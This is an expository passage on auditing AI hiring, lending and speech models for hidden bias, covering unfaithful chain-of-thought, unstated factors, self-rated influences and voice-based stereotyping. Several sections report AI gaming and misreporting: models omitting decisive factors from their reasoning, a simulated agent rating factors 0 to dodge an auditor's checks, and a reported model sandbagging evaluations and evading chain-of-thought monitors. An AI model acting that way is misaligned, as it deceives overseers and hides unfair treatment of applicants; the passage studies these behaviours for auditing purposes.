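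Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on identifying which contextual factors drove a model's decisions. A rejected applicant wants to know much the same thing, so the new focus may produce more useful audit tools than complete explanations would have. But the teams choose cases for their importance to AI safety, and they may not choose a hiring model that slightly prefers one group.

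The case for continuing the fuller program is that targeted methods mostly find what someone already suspects. A complete account of a model's parts could reveal a penalty for disability or dialect that no auditor had thought to look for. Several studies from late 2026 suggest that the parts are easier to read than researchers had believed, which would make such an account more realistic.

Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence on neurons. In the image model that had seemed most tangled, ordinary design improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, without changing the model's size or training data. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative values separately. Some jobs look unrelated until their history is known, as with a neuron that first detected the letters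 "iy," then "diy," and finally "do it yourself." Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and his figures for language models come from preliminary checks.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also wrote short descriptions of neurons, and another model used these to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage. However, the passages that didn't activate the neuron were chosen at random, which made them easier to rule out than similar passages would have been. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

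*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B activated on questions about password-cracking software and the Bible. It promoted the answer "John" both times, for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the sampled cases.

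Even if neurons were readable, an auditor would have a great many to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep their prediction error within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many per token as the smallest. In the Qwen model that Tigges and colleagues studied, 320 neurons per layer were enough for each token, which comes to 96,000 neuron activations per layer for a 300-token résumé.

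The weak activations that these tests discard could also matter for discrimination. An average rise of 2.9% in prediction error is small for most purposes, but gaps between groups in hiring tests are often only 2 or 3 percentage points. A slight preference for men could depend on activations that hardly affect the model's general performance. To rule that out, an auditor would have to repeat the hiring test with the weak activations removed and check that the gap stayed the same.

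## The reasons a model gives in words

A language model's own explanation is much easier to read than thousands of neurons. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought, and almost any model will give reasons afterward if asked. In Emily Carter's case, the model might write that she has eight years of experience but shows little evidence of leadership, and then reject her. A recruiter could check each of these statements against her résumé and still not know whether her sex had affected the decision.

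### Why the reasoning can leave out an influence

A chain of thought is part of the model's output, so it may omit some of what influenced the decision. Training usually rewards correct final answers or text that people like, and neither requires the model to list every influence.

A name can act on the verdict directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the verdict. Suppose a model describes an applicant's leadership experience as either "thin" or "adequate." It rejects 80% of applicants after writing "thin" and 30% after writing "adequate." If it writes "thin" for 60% of women and 50% of equally qualified men, the rejection rates are

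women: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60

men: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55

In this invented case, the reasoning does lead to the verdict, but it never mentions sex. Nobody could discover the five-point gap by reading one applicant's explanation.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) was an early demonstration that a model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer. Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always "(A)." Models then chose "(A)" more often on a new question, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

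Later work found similar omissions without such artificial prompts. Karvonen and Marks found that models' hiring decisions differed by race or gender even though their reasoning never mentioned either. Descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations sometimes revealed a suspicion of being tested that did not appear in the model's written output.

### Searching for factors that the reasoning omits

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to examine race and gender. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that also proposes which factors to examine. It searches for unstated factors, which are properties of the input that change a model's decisions but that the model does not cite as reasons.

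The program sorts the applications into ten groups of similar texts and picks three from each. A language model reads these 30 applications and suggests factors that might influence a decision, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. It does not see the tested model's decisions. For each factor, it writes instructions for adding the factor to an application, removing it, and recognizing it in written reasoning.

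Following these instructions, the program makes two versions of each application. For gender, the versions might differ in pronouns, a first name ("Neil" and "Neila"), or a label such as "male Director." Another language model checks the two versions for unintended differences. This check removed 42% of the proposed factors.

The model under test then decides on both versions, with reasoning. Only the pairs with different decisions are evidence of an effect. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the factor, and c the number in which it accepts only the version without it. If the factor has no effect, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far apart they are:

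χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

For example, b = 40 and c = 20 gives 400/60, or about 6.7. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 1% of the time. When the program tests many factors, some will pass the usual 5% limit by luck, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide that limit by the number of factors tested. With 50 factors, the limit is 0.1%, and a split of 40 to 20 would fail.

To save computation, the program starts with 20 applications per group and doubles the number at each stage. It drops a factor that has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance, and it declares a factor significant early only if the evidence is very strong. These rules save about a third of the runs.

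A further language model reads the reasoning in the flipped pairs and records whether it cites the factor. The program counts the factor as unstated if

(flipped pairs in which either explanation cites the factor) / (all flipped pairs) ≤ 0.30

Dismissing information from the application as "not a factor" counts as citing it, but merely repeating it does not. The language model that made these judgments agreed with human readers on 84% of 100 samples. In most of its errors, it found a citation where the readers saw none, so the program probably misses some unstated factors.

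Arcuschin and colleagues also planted biases in one model through its instructions. In 40 cases they told the model to keep the bias out of its reasoning, and the program found the bias in 34. In another 40 the model stated the bias openly, and the program correctly excluded them all.

### One sentence about religion

In the clearest example, Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a loan officer on 2,500 synthetic applications. Each application had two versions, which gave the same financial details but differed in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. The model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, without citing religion in either explanation, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other.

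A gap of 3.7 points over 2,500 pairs means about 93 more approvals for the minority religion. The reported p-value of 9.15 × 10⁻⁷ implies that roughly 350 decisions flipped, about 220 in favor of the minority religion and 130 in favor of the majority one. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the flipped cases, well below the 30% threshold.

The 130 flips in the other direction make it hard to explain a single decision. Religion may have helped some applicants and hurt others, or the model's answers may vary from run to run. Arcuschin and colleagues collected only one answer per version, so their data can't distinguish these explanations. The surplus shows that the sentence affected approvals overall, but not which of the 350 applicants owed their result to religion.

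Some versions also combined details that rarely occur together, such as the name Miguel Garcia and a Hindu affiliation, so part of the effect could come from how unusual the combination is.

### Results for seven models

Arcuschin and colleagues tested Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4. Besides the loan applications, they used 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions from Karvonen and Marks, and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table shows the effects the models did not state. If the program tested a factor in several ways, the range covers all of them.

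| Task | Favored applicants | Models affected | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | People with Black-sounding names or affiliations | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Racial or ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | People proficient in English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
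| Loans | People who write formally | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Racial or ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

The effects of race and gender are in the same direction as those Karvonen and Marks found. The language effects are new. QwQ-32B favored Spanish speakers although the job description did not mention languages. Formal writing and proficiency in English are not protected attributes, but either can be a proxy for where someone grew up or which dialect they speak. A person denied a loan partly because of informal wording would probably get an explanation that mentions debt and income but not the wording.

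Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest unstated factors, and none in admissions. It mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5% of its answers to the original applications, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. One of Grok's notes described an applicant as "likely underrepresented minority based on name." On loans, it wrote that such information was "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting." The program counts a factor as cited even when the model dismisses it, so a model can pass this test by writing that race is irrelevant while race still changes its decisions. Grok's result is therefore evidence that it was open about what it noticed, but not that its decisions were fair.

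With a 30% threshold, the program also excludes a factor that a model cites in 40% of the flipped pairs, treating it as stated even though most of the affected applicants would not see it mentioned. Arcuschin and colleagues found that the exact threshold made little difference, because models tended to cite a factor either very often or rarely.

Training a model to reason at length did not make its reasoning more complete. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a comparable model without that training, had the same number of unstated factors on the loan task, though the factors differed.

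### Small effects and proposed factors

Most of the effects are between 2 and 5 percentage points. About a third of the estimates have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so their exact size is uncertain even though they passed McNemar's test. Arcuschin and colleagues regard the results as lower bounds, since their strict rules discard weaker effects. An effect of 3 points would still mean a net change of about 3,000 decisions in 100,000 applications.

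The program can find only factors that its language model proposes or that people add. Wang, Shen and Thaler found a hiring penalty for disability, but the program did not report disability as an unstated factor. The models may have cited disability in their reasons or not responded to it, or the program may never have tested it. A factor's absence from the results is therefore weak evidence that it does not affect a model's decisions.

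Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions caused by part of the input, without implying that the shift is wrong. For example, English proficiency could be a legitimate requirement for some jobs, and a model might not mention it. They leave it to the person running the audit to judge whether a shift is wrong. Their hiring results cover only software engineering jobs.

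### Asking a model to rate its own reasons

Free text is hard to check because someone has to decide what each sentence cites. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, instead had models rate each part of a question from 0 (no influence on the answer) to 1 (decisive). They then replaced one part at a time, usually three times, and compared the rating pⱼ with the share of replacements that changed the answer, Dⱼ. For a question with m parts, the score is

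score = 1 − (1/m) Σ (pⱼ − Dⱼ)²

In a 2026 test, five Qwen and DeepSeek models rated 200 questions from each of four benchmarks. Their ratings scored an average of 0.965 on school math problems, 0.783 on questions about several paragraphs of text, 0.709 on questions involving social stereotypes, and 0.458 on yes-or-no questions that require general knowledge. A model that rated everything 0.5 would score at least 0.75, because no rating could be wrong by more than 0.5. The five models averaged less than 0.75 on the last two benchmarks.

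One question concerned an interview for an engineering job. Helen did badly on the math questions, John did well and got the offer, and the model had to say who was good at math. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered John and rated the influences as follows:

| Part of the question | Model's rating | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity, including gender | 0.0 | 1 |
| Behavior | 1.0 | 0 |
| Context | 0.7 | 0 |
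| Qualifications | 0.0 | 1 |
| Wording of the question | 0.1 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues present this as a case in which gender mattered and the model reported that it did not, but the measured effects are questionable. Their method exchanges attributes between the two people. If it swapped Helen and John, Helen would be the one who did well in the new text, and even a model with no stereotypes should change its answer to Helen. The lack of a measured effect for behavior is also odd, because the candidates' performance is the only good evidence of their math ability. The replacement may not have changed the relevant words. The case shows that a model's rating can differ sharply from a test result, but it is poor evidence that the model relied on a stereotype.

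Zhang and colleagues selected this example, and models did better in others. In one, Qwen3.6-Plus was given ten paragraphs and rated as important exactly the two that affected its answer. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Mayne and colleagues (2026) in which models' explanations of themselves helped to predict their behavior. But across the questions on stereotypes, the models often rated identity as less important than its measured effect indicated.

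Their main result concerns what an auditor with a limited budget should test. Concentrating on the factors a model rates highly rewards the model for low ratings, even though it seems efficient. Suppose replacing a factor changes the answer half the time, and an auditor tries three replacements. The measured share will vary by chance, so even an honest rating of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.083. A rating of 0 would have an expected squared error of about 0.333 if the auditor checked it. If the auditor never checks factors rated 0, that rating receives no penalty, so the model scores better with a false 0 than with an honest 0.5.

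In a simulation, an agent that chose the best possible ratings reported 36.9% of factors as 0 to avoid an auditor's checks. When the auditor picked which factors to check regardless of their ratings, the agent was always honest. Picking 10% of the checks this way made about 98% of its ratings honest.

Real models followed the same incentives when the prompt listed the reward for each choice, but much less when it only described the rule. Current models may therefore seldom give low ratings for strategic reasons, but a low rating given by mistake causes the same problem. If a résumé screener wrongly rates sex 0 and an auditor therefore doesn't test it, the auditor won't discover the error. Tests should include protected attributes and likely proxies whatever the model reports.

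### Letters that explain another system's decision

A company may use one model to make decisions and another to explain them. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) studied this arrangement in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* using random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. They trained four forests, for credit, employee promotion, remedial classes and law school admission, without protected attributes such as sex, race, age or health.

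For each forest, five language models wrote letters explaining 100 unfavorable decisions to the people concerned. The prompt gave them the person's details, the three inputs with the largest SHAP scores and the direction of each effect. It also stated that the forest had not used the protected attributes. The study therefore has a record of what each explanation should contain, which studies of chains of thought lack, but it doesn't test whether language models explain their own decisions faithfully.

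When the prompt disclosed the protected attributes, the letters mentioned on average only 1.1% to 6.8% of them, depending on the language model. Outside the data on students, 45 of the 46 mentions were disclaimers, such as a statement that gender and race had played no role. Such a disclaimer is accurate if it means that the forest did not take race as an input, but readers who understand it to rule out proxies would be concluding more than the prompt supported.

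Claude Sonnet 4.6 put these disclaimers in 38% of its law school letters to non-white applicants and 12% of those to white applicants. Changing only the stated race from non-white to white lowered the rate from 38% to 10%. Letters were limited to 250 words, so the disclaimers also displaced information about the applicant. Letters with a disclaimer covered 10.7% of the applicant's less important inputs, compared with 23.6% for letters without one.

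In the student data, some letters made the opposite mistake of citing an attribute that had no role in the outcome. GPT-4o-mini mentioned health in 27.9% of letters to students in poor health and 1.8% of letters to other students. Nearly half of these mentions claimed that health affected the outcome, contradicting the prompt. A written reason can therefore be false even when it names a protected attribute, so a rejected person could be wrong to treat it as an admission.

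Many other errors made the letters more plausible. In the data on employees, one to five years of work experience always counted in a person's favor. GPT-4o-mini presented it as a weakness in 37 of 39 cases, apparently because people commonly believe that employers prefer longer experience. More women than men had this amount of experience, which is partly why GPT-4o-mini correctly told only 37% of women whether their most important input counted for or against them, compared with 70% of men. Hiding sex from the model would not solve this, because the error follows from the years of experience.

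Larger models were much more accurate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the direction of an effect right 98.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for GPT-4o-mini. But the models were given the SHAP scores, and a language model that explains its own decision has no such list to copy from.

### Tasks that force a model to write

The argument for relying on chains of thought is strongest for difficult tasks. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish reasoning that justifies an answer afterward from reasoning the model needs to reach it. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token. If a task takes more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so anyone monitoring the text can see at least part of the work. This is a good reason to monitor the text for harmful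 plans that require many steps.

A screening decision usually requires no written reasoning steps. The fourteen models that Gao and colleagues tested answered yes or no directly, and an applicant's name can shift the probability of "yes" without any written calculation. Some parts of screening may call for written work, such as adding up the months of relevant experience in ten jobs. The reasoning would then probably show the total, but not why the model found a borderline total sufficient for one applicant and not for another. Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even when a model needs written reasoning to reach its answer, that reasoning may omit some of the information the model uses.

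As Lindsey noted, newer models also need to write less. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, describes the model as much better at completing tasks without a chain of thought. As this ability grows, the argument from necessity applies to fewer tasks.

Astra's reasoning is also less useful for detecting misconduct. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that Astra is less "monitorable" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The model's technical documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls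 the decrease "substantial."

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The company found no evidence that Astra hides secret messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, nevertheless wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT [chain-of-thought] monitoring is progressively diminishing."

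None of these tests involved hiring, and a résumé screener normally isn't told to hide anything, so the tests don't show that Astra would omit more of the factors behind a rejection than Sol would. To find out, an auditor would have to give both models the same pairs of résumés and compare how often each one cites the factor that changed its decision.

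## Signals in speech that no transcript contains

Written reasons consist of words, but a decision about a recording can depend on how someone sounds. Suppose Emily Carter records a ten-second answer for an automated job interview. A transcript would contain only her words, about 25 of them. The recording also contains her pitch, accent, rhythm and hesitations, which researchers call paralinguistic cues. A direct speech model, which takes sound as its input, can respond to these cues.

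### Why methods made for text fit speech badly

A ten-second spoken answer recorded at 16,000 samples (pressure measurements) per second consists of 160,000 numbers. An attribution method can score each of them, but a listener can't interpret a single sample. Pitch, for example, depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate. At 200 vibrations per second, one cycle takes 80 samples, so no single sample has a pitch.

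Neighboring samples also carry nearly the same information, an extreme case of the collinearity discussed earlier. Removing a hundredth of a second usually changes little, because the rest of the recording contains the same cues. *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) masked randomly chosen chunks of audio and found that both tested models' answers stayed stable until more than 60% of the recording was masked.

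An accent extends over the whole utterance, so a heat map has no single part to highlight. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies*, point out that the same signal carries the words, the speaker's identity, the accent and the emotion, so attempts to remove one of these often damage the others. Silencing part of a recording also breaks its continuity, as *Listening with Attention* (2026) notes, so the model receives an unnatural sound.

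Engineers often turn the waveform into a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. This separates high sounds from low ones, but attribution scores can still be unreadable. *Explainable Transformer-CNN Fusion for Noise-Robust Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) applied SHAP to a model that received dozens of measurements for each moment of speech. SHAP attributed the model's decisions to hundreds of tiny features spread across the utterance. One of the most important, feature 1191, describes one aspect of the sound's texture at one instant, so even a perfectly faithful score for it would be useless to a rejected applicant.

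### Nine copies of one model

Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, tested whether attribution scores for speech are at least consistent. For each of three tasks, they fine-tuned nine copies of the pretrained model wav2vec2, changing only the random seed. The tasks were identifying a speaker's gender, recognizing which of 40 speakers was talking, and working out the action, object and location in a spoken command to a device.

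The copies were between 99.0% and 99.9% accurate on average and almost always gave the same answers. Shen and colleagues therefore assumed that they relied on similar parts of each recording, and that a reliable method should highlight similar parts for all nine. They tested gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and leave-one-out, with silence as the baseline for the methods that need one. For each pair of copies, they compared the highest-scoring 20% of the input:

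agreement = average over all recordings of |Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ| / |Tᵢ|

Here Tᵢ is the top 20% for copy i, and Tᵢ ∩ Tⱼ is the part it shares with the top 20% for copy j. If a ten-second recording has 1,000 short spans, each copy's top 20% contains 200 of them. Two copies that share 90 of those spans have an agreement of 45%. Two random selections would share about 40, or 20%.

Integrated Gradients was generally the most consistent method, but its agreement stayed below 50% on most tasks. LIME did barely better than chance in most cases. It mattered less whether the method scored the waveform, the spectrogram or the output of the model's first few layers, with one clear exception. When Integrated Gradients scored the output of the first few layers, its median agreement for gender reached about 70%, although agreement varied widely between pairs of copies.

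Adding up or averaging the scores over longer stretches, including whole words, did not help, and agreement on the command tasks still didn't exceed 60%. It rose to acceptable levels only when Shen and colleagues silenced whole words and measured the effect directly. Averaging combines thousands of tiny, noisy scores, whereas silencing "bedroom" in a command removes the only evidence for the location and causes one large change. Silencing words did not work consistently for gender or speaker identity, because the speaker's voice is present in every word.

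Shen and colleagues examined reliability, which is whether a measurement gives the same result when repeated. They left validity, which is whether the scores reflect what the model used, to later work. Reliability comes first because an inconsistent method can't be right every time. If nine copies of a model rely on the same sounds but a method highlights a different set for each copy, most of those sets must be wrong, and researchers can reject the method without knowing which sounds the copies used.

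This argument assumes that the copies use the same sounds, which their near-identical answers make plausible but don't prove. When a voice reveals gender throughout a recording, two copies can rely on different moments and still give the same answer, much as retrained credit models can rely on income or debt. On the few recordings where at least one copy got the gender wrong, agreement between the copies' answers was only 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement between the attributions may therefore reflect real differences between the copies. Either way, an auditor couldn't assume that an explanation of one copy holds for another.

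A reliable method can also be invalid. One that always highlighted the loudest moments would give perfectly consistent results but explain nothing about the model.

### Separate scores for words and for tone of voice

Two years earlier, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, had tried to produce explanations that ordinary people could read. They lined up each recording with its transcript, silenced one word at a time, and recorded how far the probability of the model's answer fell. To score a paralinguistic feature p, they altered the whole recording in several ways and averaged the results:

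score of p = f(x) − average of f over the versions of x with p altered

For one recording, the command "Turn up the bedroom heat," a version of wav2vec2 correctly predicted the action "increase," the object "heat" and the location "bedroom." The table shows how much some of the changes lowered the probability of each answer.

| Change to the recording | "increase" | "heat" | "bedroom" |
|---|---|---|---|
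| Silence "up" | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Silence "bedroom" | 0.14 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Silence "heat" | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Lower the pitch | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Speed up the speech | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Add echo | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Add background noise | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

The word scores are easy to interpret. They did much better than random scores on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but both metrics favor methods that remove words.

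The 0.97 score for noise means that adding noise would ruin the prediction, not that noise in the original recording contributed to it. The pitch score is more useful for questions about discrimination, because it measures how the prediction would have changed if the same person had said the same words at a different pitch. But someone has to choose which features to alter, and software must be able to alter them cleanly, which is much harder for accent than for pitch or volume.

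### Maps of the spectrogram

Later methods score small regions of the spectrogram instead of whole words. *SPES* (2024) divides the spectrogram into patches that follow the shapes of the sounds, repeatedly masks random patches, and measures the effect on the text a model produces. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025) addresses the narrower question of why a model produced one word rather than another.

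*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, 2025) uses this contrastive method to study gender in speech translation. When a speaker says "I have become a student," an Italian translation must use either "diventata," for a woman, or "diventato," for a man. The English words don't indicate which is right, so the model has to rely on the speaker's voice or a learned default. The researchers masked patches of sound and measured how the probability of one form changed relative to the other.

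They expected pitch to matter most, but the highest scores fell in the range of the first two formants. Formants are resonances of the throat and mouth that distinguish one vowel from another, and their frequencies also differ on average between men and women. Pitch still seemed to play some part, since nearly every set of patches that changed the gender when masked included some in the pitch range.

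In the map over time, "I" was unexpectedly the highest-scoring word in 36% to 46% of the cases where masking changed the gender, depending on the language, for the more accurate of the two kinds of model tested. "I" is the same word for everyone, but its sound carries the speaker's voice, and it identifies the speaker as the person who became a student. Someone who saw "I" highlighted in a transcript could not tell that the model had used the sound of the voice.

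Masking up to 20% of the highest-scoring regions changed the gender of the translation in only 37% to 47% of cases, and Conti and colleagues focused their analysis on those cases. In the more accurate model, masking reversed 52% to 67% of feminine translations but only 19% to 25% of masculine ones. This fits their finding that the model preferred masculine forms even when it received no audio. A map of the recording can't explain that default, because the model learned it in training.

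These were small translation models trained on a single dataset. *TRACE* (2026) applies Shapley values to audio language models, masking short windows of sound to explain answers to questions such as whether a dog barked before a door slammed. Such sounds happen at definite times, so a tester can check whether the scores fall in the right place, but an accent has no definite time to check against. *Beyond saliency* (2025) describes the highlighted parts of emotional speech by properties such as pitch and loudness. These descriptions are easier to understand than numbered features, but a highlighted moment can be loud without its loudness having affected the model.

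### The same words in a man's and a woman's voice

A tester can avoid these maps by playing a model the same words in different voices. Holtermann, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI*, did this with eight audio models available in November 2025. They collected 1,370 recordings of everyday speech, some from real British and American speakers and some synthetic. Each recording of a man was matched with one of a woman saying the same words, with a similar length, accent and age where known.

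After each recording, the model had to choose which of two terms better described the speaker. There were 12 pairs of jobs, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant," and 12 pairs of adjectives, such as "logical" and "emotional." In each pair, one term was stereotypically male and the other stereotypically female. With three wordings of each question, every model made 49,320 choices about jobs and as many about adjectives. Holtermann and colleagues measured stereotyping by the log odds ratio:

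LOR = log [ (male terms for men × female terms for women) / (male terms for women × female terms for men) ]

Each phrase in the formula stands for a number of choices. A value of 0 means the speaker's gender made no difference overall, and a positive value means the choices followed the stereotype. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest value for jobs, 0.63, so the odds that it chose the male job were about 1.9 times as high for men as for women. If it chose the male job for half the women, for example, it would choose it for about 65% of the men. Llama-Omni, Voxtral and MERaLiON-2 showed no significant stereotyping.

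Holtermann and colleagues then gave models the same words as text, with a common male or female first name to indicate the speaker. The table compares the log odds ratios for four models.

| Model | Jobs, voice | Jobs, text | Adjectives, voice | Adjectives, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
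| GPT-4o Audio | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Voice had a stronger effect than a name in every comparison except GPT-4o Audio's choice of jobs, where the name had a much stronger effect. GPT-4o's small difference for adjectives was not statistically significant. An employer who tested a model only with names on transcripts could badly underestimate or overestimate its response to voices. A voice may be a clearer sign of gender than one name at the start of a passage, so the comparison doesn't establish that sound is inherently more biasing than text.

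In another test, the models received recordings of a man and a woman saying the same words and wrote a short profile of each speaker. Gemini 2.5 Pro used "engaging" and "collaborative" much more often for women and "authoritative" and "analytical" much more often for men.

### Models that can recognize gender

Holtermann and colleagues also asked the models to identify each speaker's gender. Accuracy ranged from 36% for Llama-Omni to 99% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the more accurate models also stereotyped more. Several standard benchmarks score models on gender recognition, so developers who train models to do well on them may unintentionally encourage stereotyping.

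This explanation is plausible, because a model can't treat men and women differently if it can't detect any difference between their voices. But the comparison covers only seven models, and the more accurate ones also tended to be larger and more capable in other ways, which might explain the pattern instead.

GPT-4o Audio consistently declined to identify gender because of a safeguard, so the researchers left it out of this comparison. The model's choices still slightly followed gender stereotypes. A model that refuses to name a speaker's gender may therefore still be influenced by it, just as a written explanation can omit a factor that changed the decision.

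### Changing the pitch

To find out which part of the voice mattered, Holtermann and colleagues sorted the recordings into eight equal groups by pitch. All eight models chose female terms more often for the highest voices than for the lowest. For jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of choosing female terms rose from 49.9% to 68.2%. But high and low voices also differ in other ways, and sorting by pitch may put recordings that had been matched for their words into different groups.

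The researchers therefore used a computer to lower the highest voices in steps, from a median of 219 Hz to the lowest group's 99 Hz, and repeated the questions about adjectives. As the pitch fell, the models chose female terms less and less often. Gemini 2.5 Pro had originally chosen female adjectives for the highest voices 61.2% of the time. At the step that came closest to the lowest voices, the rate was 47.1%, compared with 46.6% for the lowest voices.

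The final match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the step with the closest result. The gradual change is better evidence because the model's choices shifted with the size of the edit while the words and speakers stayed the same, so something the edit changed must have caused the shift.

Pitch might not be the only cause. The researchers found that their software affected the models' choices even when it moved the pitch too little to hear. To correct for this, they ran the unaltered groups through the software with a negligible shift and used the results as a new baseline. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate of female adjectives for the lowest voices was 25.2% in the original recordings and 34.2% in this baseline. That 9-point change is larger than the original difference between the highest and lowest voices, which was 7.9 points. Without the correction, a tester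 could have mistaken a side effect of the software for an effect of pitch. The correction removes side effects that any use of the software causes, but not those that grow with larger shifts, and the largest shift here was more than an octave.

Software that lowers pitch can also lower the formants, which Conti and colleagues found more important than pitch in their translation models. The two studies' findings may therefore agree more than they seem to. To separate the two causes, a tester could change the pitch while keeping the formants fixed, then do the reverse.

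Holtermann and colleagues suggest that adjusting pitch might help reduce bias, but say that researchers still need to measure its effect on the models' general performance. In the experiment, the models had to choose between two stereotyped terms after hearing speech that had nothing to do with a job, so it doesn't measure bias in hiring. A system that scores interview answers has much more relevant information, and a voice may influence it less.

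### Cloned accents and open-ended answers

In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) used voice cloning to vary accents. They cloned a man's and a woman's voice for each of six English accents from short samples, then generated recordings of the same 40 questions in all 12 voices, with and without hesitations. Three speech models answered each of the 960 recordings, producing 2,880 responses. Another language model rated the responses without information about the speaker.

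The ratings showed no significant overall effect of accent, but answers to the Eastern European voices lost 192 direct comparisons and won 142, excluding ties. Eighteen human judges also found answers to the Eastern European and Chinese voices less helpful than answers to the US voices. The answers were equally polite, so the difference was in how specific and useful the advice was. When asked to name the accents, the models were right 19.4% of the time, barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing. A model's failure to name an accent is therefore weak evidence that the accent has no effect on it.

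The main weakness is that each combination of accent and gender had only one voice. The Eastern European woman's voice received the least helpful answers on average, but the cause might be something else about her voice or an error in cloning it. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these causes.

*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of real people and let 12 models answer freely. In one of five tasks, the model acted as a senior human resources manager and assessed a candidate's competence, style, cultural fit and pay. Other tasks included suggesting hobbies and writing the speaker a short story about an imaginary person. The researchers scored how much the mix of answers differed between groups, from 0 (identical mixes) to 100 (no overlap).

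For gender, the average difference was 14.0 for hobbies but only 1.9 for the candidate review, where 5 of the 12 models showed a significant difference. In the main accent test, only one model did. These results offer limited reassurance about hiring. The gender test used recordings of actors reading neutral sentences rather than answers from job candidates, and a model that gives nearly everyone the same review will show little difference whatever it has inferred about the speaker.

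*VIBE* also uses a stricter statistical test than Holtermann and colleagues, whose main test treats every choice as independent. It shuffles the group labels among speakers, not recordings, because several answers about one voice are not independent evidence about a group. Holtermann and colleagues' large effects would probably remain significant under a stricter test, but their smallest, such as 0.05 for GPT-4o Audio, are less certain than they appear.

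### What altered audio can establish

Each way of making a pair of recordings holds some things constant and changes others along with the attribute of interest.

| Method | What stays the same | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Two people read the same text | The words | Everything else about their voices, and the recording conditions |
| Software speaks the text in two cloned voices | The words and the software | The individual voices, and errors in cloning them |
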